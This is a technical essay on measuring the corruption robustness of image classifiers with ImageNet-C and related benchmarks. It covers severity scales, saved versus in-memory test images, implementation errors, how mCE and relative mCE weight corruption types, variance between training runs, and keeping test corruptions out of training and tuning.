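Fog and contrast are equally hard at level 1, but at level 5 accuracy is 41 percentage points lower on contrast. Fog at level 5 is about as hard as contrast at level 3. Accuracy roughly follows the amount of contrast left in the image, and it barely changes between fog levels 3 and 4, which have the same fog thickness. A claim such as "the model copes with corruptions up to level 3" therefore means different things for different corruption types. ImageNet-C's score adjusts for each type's overall difficulty by dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's, but this doesn't make individual levels comparable across types.

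### Measuring severity by visible change

The same setting can also affect pictures differently. Brightening a dark photograph may make the object easier to see, while brightening a pale one by the same amount washes it out. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that severity should be measured by how much the picture changes, not by the setting.

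Their measure relies on Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing formula that compares a distorted picture with its original and estimates how much of the visual information survives. A score of 1 means perfect quality, 0 means that nothing is left, and a score above 1 means that the change improved the picture. Hu and colleagues define the visual change as

$$\Delta_v=1-\mathrm{VIF},$$

and set it to 0 if the change improves the picture or if a second formula indicates that people cannot see it.

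They then asked about 2,000 people to recognise cars in pictures with eight kinds of distortion, and estimated how much visual change people tolerate before their accuracy drops. For frost, people's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84. A model passes the resulting test if its accuracy does not drop within the range that people tolerate. Such a limit has a clearer meaning than "level 3", especially for a system that takes over a task from people. But the limits come from recognising cars, and another task may need a new experiment.

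Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, dispense with levels altogether. They draw the setting at random from its whole range, distort a picture, and compute the visual change. After doing this for 50,000 pictures per corruption, they plot the model's accuracy against the visual change and fit a smooth curve. The score is the area under the curve,

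$$\mathcal{R}_a=\int_0^1 s(v)\,dv,$$

where $s(v)$ is the accuracy on pictures with a visual change of $v$. Every degree of visible damage, from none to total, has the same weight. ImageNet-C's average, by contrast, depends on where the five preset levels happen to fall.

The intensity levels in ImageNet-C often fall close together. Shen and colleagues divided the range of visual change into 40 equal parts and counted how many contained at least 20 pictures. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the range for brightness, 44% for Gaussian noise and only 33% for motion blur and glass blur. Their own test sets covered 87% to 100% for most distortions, but only 59% for shot noise and 64% for impulse noise, because evenly spread settings produce few pictures with slight noise.

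The gaps can change which model looks better. Almost none of ImageNet-C's pictures with Gaussian noise have a visual change below 0.5, so its score hardly reflects how models handle mild noise. Shen and colleagues compared two versions of a network trained on pictures with artificially altered textures. One did better on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the other did better over the full range.

Corruptions that cause the same amount of visual change can still differ in difficulty. Shen and colleagues also tested 7,718 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. For every corruption, people's accuracy fell slowly at first and then much faster, but the faster drop began at different amounts of visual change for different corruptions. The four noise types had nearly identical curves, as did five of the blurs.

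VIF also works only for distortions that change pixel values in place. It cannot grade a rotation or an elastic transformation, so a suite that includes these needs another scale for them. Giving equal weight to every degree of damage is a choice, and Shen and colleagues note that a tester could instead give more weight to heavy snow for a system that will work in the Arctic.

A more modest alternative is to use more preset levels. ImageNet-CCC, a benchmark for models that adapt while in use, has 20 settings per parameter instead of five, according to Shen and colleagues. This fills some of the gaps between levels but doesn't ensure that the settings cover the range of visible change.

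### Leaving out the strongest level

*SwordBench* runs its ImageNet-C tests mainly at level 4 and omits level 5 because damage that severe often hides the object, which makes classification impractical. Gaussian noise noticeably reduces the accuracy of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images, from level 3 onwards, while shot noise does so only from level 4.

The omission makes sense for that benchmark, which tests whether a method can undo the effect of a corruption. If the object is no longer visible, no method can recover the right answer. The omission is harder to justify in a general robustness test. *SwordBench* reports that CLIP's accuracy drops most at level 5, but a large drop doesn't prove that the object is hidden. In the figures above, Inception v3 still labelled 51% of the pictures with level 5 fog correctly, choosing among 1,000 categories, so the object cannot have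 been hidden in most of them. A version trained on noisy pictures reached 57% on level 5 Gaussian noise.

Dropping level 5 for every corruption type discards usable images along with unusable ones, and the average can no longer be compared with published scores. Testing only at level 5, as *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* does, does not measure how a model handles mild damage. A tester who doubts that level 5 images are usable can report accuracy separately for each level and check whether people can still name the object in a sample of images from each type.

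### Saved pictures and pictures distorted in memory

A tester can download the corrupted ImageNet-C pictures or run the corruption functions on the original photographs during the test, keeping the results in memory. These two methods can give very different scores.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files. JPEG compression discards some fine detail, and random noise consists largely of fine detail, so compression changes the noise itself. People can hardly see the difference. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* compares the two methods on two copies of Inception v3, one trained on clean pictures and the other on pictures with Gaussian noise. The table gives their accuracy averaged over the five levels:

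| | Clean-trained, in memory | Clean-trained, saved files | Noise-trained, in memory | Noise-trained, saved files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 36.6% | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 34.3% | 67.5% | 38.8% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 34.7% | 66.4% | 37.7% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 31.1% | 43.4% | 32.9% |
| Zoom blur | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.0% | 33.1% |

On Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network leads by 27 points when images are tested in memory, but by less than 4 on the saved, compressed files. At level 5, its accuracy falls from 57% in memory to 10% on the saved files. It labels one picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" afterwards. The network had apparently learned to handle pure Gaussian noise, but failed when compression slightly altered that noise.

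The choice of method can reverse a ranking. On the mildest contrast corruption, the clean-trained network is ahead in memory, by 68.2% to 66.5%, but behind on the saved files, by 62.5% to 63.9%. The ranking also reverses on mild fog.

The paper attributes these differences to compression. That explanation is convincing for noise but less so for defocus blur. Blur leaves little fine detail for compression to damage, yet the clean-trained network still loses 9 points. Another difference between the two sets of pictures, such as their size, may have contributed.

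The instructions for the official code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, strongly recommend the saved files because they make the test repeatable. These files are the right choice for comparison with published scores, since most testers will have used them. But a score on the saved noise files measures robustness to noise and compression together. A team that builds its own suite can avoid adding compression by saving images in a lossless format. The small-picture benchmark CIFAR-10-C does this by storing the pixel values directly. A report should state whether the tester used the saved files or built a new suite.

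### Other mistakes and how they show

Blur settings are in pixels, so their effect depends on the size of the image. A disc of radius 10 is 21 pixels wide, which is about a tenth of the width of an ImageNet image but two thirds of the width of a 32-pixel one. YAMLE's copy therefore has separate settings for small images, with a maximum blur radius of 1.5 at 32 pixels. It also reduces the speckle noise settings from 0.15–0.6 to 0.06–0.2. With the large-image settings, small blurred images become unrecognisable and accuracy drops close to chance.

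The PyPI package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* requires a 224 by 224 pixel image with values from 0 to 255. Many programs instead store values from 0 to 1. If a function divides these by 255 again, the image turns almost black before the function adds any distortion, and accuracy collapses even at level 1 of the easiest corruption types.

The package's description also allows a severity of 0, which a tester might take to mean no distortion. In YAMLE's copy, however, 0 selects the strongest setting, because the functions look up the setting at position "severity minus one" and Python reads position −1 as the last item in a list. A tester can recognize this mistake when level 0 is as hard as level 5.

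**Order of cropping and distorting.** A tester should bring the photograph to its final size before distorting it. Shrinking a distorted picture from 448 pixels wide to 224 by averaging every four pixels into one roughly halves the strength of speckle noise, so level 5 acts like a setting of 0.3, which lies between levels 2 and 3. Blur discs also shrink by half. This makes the noise and blur tests too easy but hardly affects brightness and contrast. TensorFlow's data library corrected the order of cropping and resizing in its version of ImageNet-C, along with the file encoding, so scores from before and after that correction may not be comparable.

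A random seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so that a second run produces the same pictures. TensorFlow's version uses a fixed seed. Over all 50,000 validation pictures, changing the seed rarely changes a model's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. On a sample of 500 pictures, though, accuracy can change by several points, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

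A fixed seed can also cause an error. The image library imgaug lets the user pass a seed each time a function distorts a picture. If a program passes the same seed every time, all the pictures get the same noise pattern or fog cloud, and the test loses the variety that Hendrycks and Dietterich built in. Comparing a few foggy pictures side by side makes the repetition obvious.

The corruption functions depend on other software, which testers may be unable to install. For this reason, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports no in-memory results for motion blur, snow and frost. Its in-memory average covers 11 corruption types, while its average for saved files covers more, so in-memory and saved-file results can be compared fairly only on individual types.

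People who adapt the code may also change what it does. YAMLE's copy has a rewritten motion blur, which avoids one of these dependencies, and its snow function uses the same blur for the falling flakes. A rewritten blur with the same name and the same five levels can change a score without any warning. The problem with YAMLE's frost function is more noticeable, because the function stops with an error on any picture larger than 64 pixels, although the code lists settings for larger pictures.

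A tester can catch most of these mistakes by running AlexNet first, because a correct set-up should come close to AlexNet's published error for each distortion type on the saved files. If the error is far too high for every type, the images are probably the wrong size or their values are in the wrong range. If the error is too low only for noise and blur, the program probably shrinks the images after distorting them. If only one type's error is off, its distortion function may have been changed.

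## Averaging the errors

Testing a model on all of ImageNet-C gives 75 error rates, one for each of the 15 corruption types at each of the five severity levels. Researchers summarize them as a plain mean, a mean Corruption Error (mCE) or a relative mCE. These scores weight the errors differently, so they can rank models in different orders.

### From 75 error rates to one score

Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on pictures with corruption $c$ at severity level $s$. The plain mean is

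$$\text{mean error}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}.$$

This is the share of all distorted pictures that the model labels wrongly. For ResNet-50 it is 60.8%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to adjust for the fact that some types are harder than others. For each type, they add up the model's errors over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. The result is the Corruption Error:

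$$\mathrm{CE}_{c}^{f}=\frac{E_{1,c}^{f}+E_{2,c}^{f}+\dots+E_{5,c}^{f}}{E_{1,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}+E_{2,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}+\dots+E_{5,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mCE is the average of the 15 Corruption Errors (CEs). Researchers usually multiply both measures by 100. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error averages 70.7% over the five levels and AlexNet's averages 88.6%, so ResNet-50's CE is 100 × 70.7/88.6, or about 80. Using averages instead of sums gives the same ratio because both sums are divided by five.

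The relative CE compares how much the two models' errors rise above their clean errors:

$$\text{Relative CE}_{c}^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

This formula appears in the 2019 paper without the inner brackets, so a reader could think the clean error is subtracted only once. Only the version above fits the published results. With clean errors of 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet, the relative CE on Gaussian noise is (70.7 − 23.9)/(88.6 − 43.5), which gives the published value of 104. Subtracting the clean error once from each sum would give about 83.

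The table shows the whole calculation for ResNet-50. The network's errors follow from the accuracies that Rusak and colleagues list, and the other columns come from Hendrycks and Dietterich.

| Type | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.7% | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 73.0% | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 76.2% | 83 | 107 |
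| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 61.3% | 75 | 97 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6% | 73.2% | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 61.3% | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 63.8% | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7% | 67.5% | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7% | 61.9% | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54.2% | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32.0% | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 60.9% | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6% | 54.8% | 85 | 146 |
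| Pixelation | 71.8% | 55.2% | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG | 60.7% | 46.6% | 77 | 132 |
| Average | 78.9% | 60.8% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

An mCE is often written with a percent sign, but it is not an error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but mislabels 60.8% of the distorted pictures. The score can also exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a small network that makes slightly more errors than AlexNet, has an mCE of 104.4.

The order of the steps matters too. Averaging the errors before dividing gives 60.8/78.9, or 77.1%, which is not the mCE.

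### How the division weights the types

Suppose a new training method lowers a model's error by five percentage points on a single corruption type. The effect on the score depends on AlexNet's error for that type:

| | Brightness | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's error | 56.5% | 88.6% |
| Fall in CE | 5/0.565 = 8.8 | 5/0.886 = 5.6 |
| Fall in mCE | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet's rise above its clean error | 13.0 points | 45.1 points |
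| Fall in relative CE | 38 | 11 |

Classifying a given number of additional pictures correctly lowers a model's mCE about one and a half times as much for brightness as for Gaussian noise. In the relative mCE, brightness counts three and a half times as much as Gaussian noise, because the score divides by the increase in AlexNet's error, and brightness changes raise that error only slightly. A single corruption type that hardly affects AlexNet can therefore distort a relative mCE. For example, SqueezeNet's relative CE on JPEG compression is 229, which alone raises its relative mCE from 110 to 117.9.

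Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes equal proportional improvements count equally. A model with half of AlexNet's errors on a corruption type has a corruption error (CE) of 50, whether the type is easy or hard. But AlexNet's errors measure difficulty for one network from 2012, so that network's weaknesses set the weights for every later model.

The weights can affect comparisons between models. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) reports results for ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, two of which have the same mCE, 75.03. One mislabels 57.0% of the noisy pictures and 57.8% of those with digital corruptions, while the other mislabels 78.6% and 48.6%. Their unweighted means, calculated from the errors in the four groups, are 58.1% and 59.5%. The second model has the higher mean error but does better on the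 digital group, which contains three of the four corruption types on which AlexNet makes the fewest errors.

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference would do, even an imaginary model that is always wrong. Its error would be 100% on every corruption, so dividing by it would make the mCE a plain mean. Benchmarks for other kinds of images have used other references. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, divides by the errors of a VGG16 network and averages over ten corruption types. It also gives the reference model a score of 1 instead of 100. An mCE of 0.8 on uTHCD-C is not comparable to an mCE of 80 on ImageNet-C.

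Testers on ImageNet-C rarely need to run AlexNet to get the divisors. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors to six decimal places, including those for the four extra corruption types, and OpenMMLab's *mmcls.evaluation.metrics.corruption_error* code includes such values as constants. These values apply to the standard saved files. A tester who corrupts images in memory should run AlexNet on those same images, since the saved files are often harder to classify. Fischer and Alemi (2020) warn in *CEB Improves Model Robustness* that researchers have used slightly different versions of the test, and they name the source of both their images and their AlexNet figures.

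### Better models or more robust ones?

Hendrycks and Dietterich used the two scores to ask whether seven years of progress on clean photographs had also made networks more robust. These are some of their results:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
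| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by 23 points, but the relative mCE rose by 5. ResNet-50's error rate is 19.6 percentage points lower than AlexNet's on clean pictures and 18.1 points lower on distorted ones, so distortion raises its error rate by 1.5 points more. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed and that the lower mCE came mostly from better clean accuracy.

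That conclusion depends on counting losses in percentage points. AlexNet is right on 56.5% of clean pictures and 21.1% of distorted ones, so it keeps 37% of its accuracy. ResNet-50 goes from 76.1% to 39.2% and keeps 52%. ResNet-50 is clearly more robust than AlexNet when measured by the share of accuracy kept, which Laugros and colleagues used in their experiments. A weak model has less accuracy to lose, which makes its relative score look better. A program that answered "cat" to every picture would have a relative mCE of 0, the same as a model that no corruption harms, but its mCE would be about 129.

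The newer networks in the table improve on both scores. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower error on distorted pictures, so clean accuracy cannot explain its advantage. ResNeXt-101's clean error is only 2.9 points lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 14.5 points lower and its relative mCE 24.9 points lower. DenseNets and ResNeXts combine more internal features than ResNets do, and the larger network in each family is more robust. Shrinking CondenseNet, an already compact network, raised its mCE from 80.8 to 84.6.

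Scores have since fallen much further. The leaderboard *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C* lists DINOv2, a 2023 model trained on extra data, at 28.2.

The mCE and relative mCE rank several pairs of networks differently. ResNet-50 beats ResNet-18 by 8 points on mCE but is slightly behind on relative mCE. VGG-11 beats SqueezeNet by 11 points on mCE but trails it by 5 on relative mCE. This happens when one network has a much lower clean error but a larger rise under corruption. The mCE or the plain mean is better for choosing a network to use, because both reflect how often it will be wrong. The relative mCE is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a change to a network did more than raise its clean accuracy.

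### What choosing eleven types does

A developer who wants to report errors only on distortions unlike the training data may have to drop some types from the average. One can compute the effect from ResNet-50's 15 rounded CE values, which add up to 1,153.

ResNet-50's average score over eleven corruption types is 74.5 if the three noises and frosted glass blur, its four hardest types, are left out, and 80.4 if frost, fog, brightness and contrast are left out instead. This 6-point difference is larger than the difference between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The choice of types matters even more in the plain mean, which does not adjust for easy and hard types. The first list gives a mean error of 56.3% and the second 64.0%.

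Such choices can also reverse a ranking. AugMix is a training method that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed, in which a network learns from blends of rotated, shifted and otherwise edited copies of each picture. ANT3×3, from Rusak and colleagues, trains a network against noise patterns that a second network generates to mislead it. These averages use the rounded CE values that Rusak and colleagues give for the two methods:

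| Types in the average | AugMix | ANT3×3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 65.3 | 63.3 |
| Without three noises and glass blur | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| Without frost, fog, brightness and contrast | 66.8 | 62.8 |

ANT3×3 leads AugMix by 2 points on the full suite, trails it by 5 on the first list of eleven and leads it by 4 on the second. Its advantage comes from noise, where its CE is about 40 and AugMix's is about 67. Rusak and colleagues report accuracy both with and without the noise types, so readers can see this.

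A narrow list of corruptions can also make a harmful method look useful. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried cleaning the pictures with a standard noise-removal program before ResNet-50 classified them. This helped with noise, but the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect the program also smoothed away fine details in pictures with other corruptions.

### Equal weights

Giving all 15 corruption types the same weight is a choice, and so is leaving a type out, which gives it a weight of zero. No one knows how often each type occurs in pictures in general.

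The frequency of each type of corruption may be roughly known for a particular camera. If half of its faulty pictures were too bright and the other fourteen types shared the rest equally, ResNet-50's expected error would be 47% rather than 60.8%. If noise made up half, with its three kinds equally common, the expected error would be about 66%. Anyone can do this calculation for their own camera if the model's developer has published the error for each type.

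The average also gives the severity levels equal weight, though mild faults may well be more common than severe ones. If a camera's blur is usually slight, the average should give more weight to levels 1 and 2.

### One name for several scores

Researchers use "mCE" for more than one calculation. Calian and colleagues use it for the plain mean error on CIFAR-10-C, where their best result is 7.83%, and for the AlexNet-weighted score on ImageNet-C, where their best is 62.90%. Much of the difference is because CIFAR-10-C has ten classes and ImageNet-C has 1,000, but the weighting also means the ImageNet-C score is not the percentage of wrong answers. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues avoid the confusion by calling the CIFAR version an unnormalized corruption error.

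*Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) also uses "mCE" for a plain mean of the errors, over 19 corruption types. It reports a second mean that excludes the four noise types, because its models were trained on noise-like distortions.

Papers also use "relative" in different ways. *PushPull-Net* (2024) uses "absolute mean corruption error" for an error that is not divided by a baseline's errors, and "relative" for one that is. With AlexNet as the baseline, ResNet-50's relative score would be 76.7 by this definition, but its relative mCE is 105.0 by the 2019 definition.

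*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses a similar name for a different measure. It tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. The measure divides the accuracy a model loses when a picture is distorted by the accuracy it gains from seeing the undistorted picture instead of no picture. At 100%, the model does no better with the distorted picture than with none. This measure suits questions that a model can partly answer from the text alone.

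The measure becomes unstable when a model gains little from seeing the picture. On one set of 532 questions, the model Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the pictures, and its average score was −6.8%, as if distortion improved its answers. That score reflects a difference of about half a percentage point, or two to three questions.

### Severity 5 on its own

Some researchers report results only for the strongest level of corruption. *Tempora* (2026) does so for nine methods of test-time adaptation, in which a network keeps adjusting to the images it receives while in use.

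Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran three such methods on all 75 combinations of type and level in CIFAR-10-C. The table gives the average accuracy of the unadapted network and of the same network with TENT, a method that adjusts some of its settings to make its answers more confident:

| Severity | Unadapted | With TENT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
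| 1 | 86.9% | 90.9% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 81.3% | 89.1% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 74.9% | 87.6% | 12.6 |
| 4 | 67.6% | 84.8% | 17.2 |
| 5 | 56.5% | 81.4% | 24.9 |

A paper that reported only level 5 would show almost twice the average gain of 13.3 points and would miss every case in which adaptation lowered accuracy. Each of the three methods lowered it in six or seven of the 75 combinations, all at levels 1 to 3. These were mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast and focus, which the unadapted network already handled well. Adaptation might therefore make the network worse in an application where most pictures have only slight faults of this kind.

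### Averages that hide a failure

Even an average over all types and levels can improve while a model becomes nearly useless on one type. Rusak and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet trained to resist universal adversarial changes, which are single patterns that each fool a network on many pictures. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C is 22.2%, slightly above the ordinary AlexNet's 21.1%. But accuracy fell from 18.1% to 4.3% on fog and from 14.7% to 4.8% on contrast. Gains on noise, pixelation and JPEG compression offset these losses in the average. The model's mCE of about 98.7 is also a small improvement.

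Two models with similar average errors may suit very different uses. On CIFAR-10-C, Calian and colleagues report a mean error of 24.6% for a network trained with a method called SAM and 23.6% for one with adversarial training. The SAM network mislabels 49% of noisy pictures and 13% of pictures with weather effects, while the adversarially trained network mislabels 21% and 26%. The adversarially trained network is the better choice for a noisy sensor, and the SAM network is probably better for an outdoor camera in good light.

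Saxena and colleagues report several extra measures to show such failures. Their test has 133 settings, counting each distortion at each strength. One measure is the largest fall in accuracy on any setting, and another is the share of settings on which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. On a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, Molmo2-8B loses less accuracy than Qwen3-VL-8B on average (2.1 points against 2.5) but more on its worst setting (33.9 points against 30.2).

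### Differences between training runs

Two runs of the same training program produce slightly different networks because training involves random choices, such as the network's starting values and the order of the pictures. These differences hardly change the error rate on clean pictures but can change it more on distorted ones.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. They then tested all of them on some of the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C:

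| Pictures | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Brightness, level 5 | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Contrast, level 5 | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelation, level 5 | 19.7% | 2.4 |

Two networks trained with the same program could easily differ by 5 points on pixelation. Neither clean accuracy nor results on the other corruptions gave much indication of which networks would do well. Ordinary training doesn't push networks towards solutions that withstand pixelation, so whether a network finds one is a matter of chance.

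Averaging over many corruption types evens out only some of this variation. *Suppress and Diversify* reports eight runs of its method on ResNet-18. Clean accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 68.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. The paper describes this variance as minimal. All eight runs beat the ordinary network's 32.9%, so the method very probably helps. But the gain ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 points, and the paper gives only one run of the ordinary network.

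If other methods vary as much, a difference of 1 point between two single runs is weak evidence that one method is better. With eight runs of each method, the standard error of the difference would be about half a point. Training eight networks takes a lot of compute, which is probably why many papers give one result without an error bar. *uTHCD-C* gives a mean and standard deviation over five runs, each on a different split of the data.

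An error bar should come with an explanation of what varied. Guha Majumdar and Saha give a 95% interval of 10.3 to 16.3 points for TENT's average gain, which they obtained by repeatedly resampling the 75 combinations of corruption type and level. The interval therefore reflects how unevenly the gain is spread over the corruptions. It doesn't show how the gain would change with another training run, since they tested only one trained network. It is also probably too narrow, because the five levels of a corruption are not independent observations.

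They add that the ranking of the three adaptation methods is uncertain because their intervals overlap. Overlap is a weak test here, since all three methods were run on the same 75 combinations. An interval for the per-combination difference between two methods would be more informative. TENT has a higher average than the other two at every severity level.

Training code can matter as much as the seed. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, but *The Many Faces* (2021) reports 80.6 for a ResNet-50 trained with a different codebase. This difference affects comparisons on the public leaderboard, where a method called Patch Uniform has an mCE of 74.3. Hendrycks and Dietterich note beside the table that its developers started from a baseline of 80.6, so the method improved mCE by 6.3 points, rather than the 2.4 points suggested by a comparison with the 76.7 network.

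### Stability from frame to frame

ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark for stability, consists of short sequences of more than 30 frames. In one, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. In others it slowly becomes brighter, rotates or changes size. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the model gives different labels:

$$\text{flip probability}=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m\,(n-1)}.$$

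Here $m$ is the number of sequences, $n$ the number of frames in each, and $k_i$ the number of times the model's label changes during sequence $i$. For noise, each frame is a new noisy copy of the original, so its label is compared with the label of the clean first frame instead of the previous frame.

When a picture slowly changes size, ResNet-18 has a flip probability of 15.6%, or four to five changes of label in 30 steps. AlexNet's is 23.5%. Dividing ResNet-18's flip probability by AlexNet's gives a flip rate of 66%, and the average of these rates over the ten kinds of change is the mean Flip Rate (mFR). Another score, the mean Top-5 Distance, measures how much the model's five most probable labels change rank.

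A more stable model is not always more accurate. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18, 88.9 against 84.7, but a better mFR, 66.9 against 72.8. The flip probability does not depend on the correct label, so a model that predicts the same wrong label on every frame gets a perfect score. For this reason, the flip probability is only useful alongside an error rate.

### What a report should state

An adequate entry for ResNet-50 would fit in a few lines:

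A ResNet-50 from a single training run on clean ImageNet photographs, with standard cropping and mirroring, had a clean error of 23.9%. Its mean error on ImageNet-C was 60.8%, measured on the saved 224×224-pixel JPEG files across all 15 corruption types at levels 1 to 5. Its mCE was 76.7, with AlexNet's published errors as the reference, and its relative mCE was 105.0. Its error was highest on impulse noise, at 76.2%.

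A table of errors for each corruption type and severity level should accompany the average error. A reader can use these 75 numbers to compute any of the scores, apply other weights, or drop types that resemble another model's training data. If the developer leaves out some types, the entry should name them, give the reason, and also report the average over all types.

A claim that a new method improves robustness also needs results for the ordinary network, trained with the same code and tested on the same files. Both networks need several runs, reported with the mean and spread.

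## Keeping the test distortions unseen

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to test how networks handle new distortions. People do this well and can recognise a friend through an Instagram filter they have never seen before. The benchmark can only test this ability if the 15 corruption types stay out of the network's training. The images and the code that generates them are public, so this depends on how careful researchers are when they use the benchmark and on what they disclose about training.

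### What the protocol allows

Researchers may train a network on the ImageNet training photographs and any other training data before testing it on ImageNet-C. They may also use ordinary augmentation, meaning random changes to the training pictures such as cropping and mirroring, and distortions outside the benchmark, such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test distortions and ask anyone who does to state it clearly.

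Tuning, like training, should not use the test corruptions. Tuning means choosing settings, such as the strength of an augmentation, by comparing the resulting networks. Someone who tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best ImageNet-C score has fitted the settings to the test, even if none of the twenty networks trained on a corrupted image. The four extra corruption types, which include speckle noise, are meant for these comparisons.

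Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, follow most of this. Their method freezes a network's first layers early in training, or later resets them to an early state. They use the corrupted pictures only for testing, and they state that their basic training recipe leaves out AugMix and other advanced augmentations. Resetting the layers raises a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 43.1%. A version with stronger augmentation reaches 46.5% and is marked with an asterisk to distinguish it. The gain to 43.1% cannot come from training on distortions that resemble the test ones, because the basic recipe includes none.

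Yang and colleagues choose when to freeze the layers by checking how well those layers preserve the content of corrupted pictures. If the corruptions they used were among the 15 in the test, they tuned their method on the test.

### How much a breach is worth

Rusak and colleagues showed how far training on a test corruption can raise the score. They took a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained several versions of it further on batches of half clean and half noisy images. One version was trained on Gaussian noise, with its strength sampled from the five settings in ImageNet-C, which range from 0.08 to 0.38. Another used a single strength of 0.5, higher than any in the test. A third used speckle noise generated with the benchmark's code.

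The table gives their accuracies on ImageNet-C, along with those of two methods that don't train on noise, AugMix and Stylized ImageNet. Stylized ImageNet trains partly on photographs repainted in other styles.

| ResNet-50 trained with | All 15 types | 3 noise types | 12 other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs only | 39.2% | 27% | 42.3% |
| Speckle noise | 46.4% | 54% | 44.6% |
| Gaussian noise, the five test strengths | 49.2% | 65% | 45.2% |
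| Gaussian noise, strength 0.5 | 49.4% | 58% | 47.1% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 45.2% | 39% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 40% | 50.4% |

The network trained at the five test strengths most clearly breaks the rule that test distortions stay unseen. It gains 10 points over the ordinary network on the full benchmark but only 2.9 points on the 12 types that are not noise. The three noise types make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for about three quarters of the gain. This network beats AugMix by almost a point on the full average, although it is 5 points behind on the 12 other types.

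Of the two networks trained on Gaussian noise, the one trained at exactly the test's settings scores 7 points higher on noise than the one trained at 0.5, but about 2 points lower on everything else. Fitting the test closely can therefore make a network worse at distortions it wasn't trained on.

Rusak and colleagues deal with this openly, by putting an accuracy in brackets when the training included a corruption from the test.

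### Speckle noise, the hard case

The speckle-trained network was not trained on any of the 15 test types, so it would pass a check that compares corruptions by name. It scored 46.4%, better than almost every earlier method for ResNet-50 and within 2 points of AugMix, the best of them. The network trained on Gaussian noise of strength 0.5 beat AugMix by a point. Rusak and colleagues interpret these results as real generalisation, meaning that simple noise training at a well-chosen strength helps against corruptions the network has not seen.

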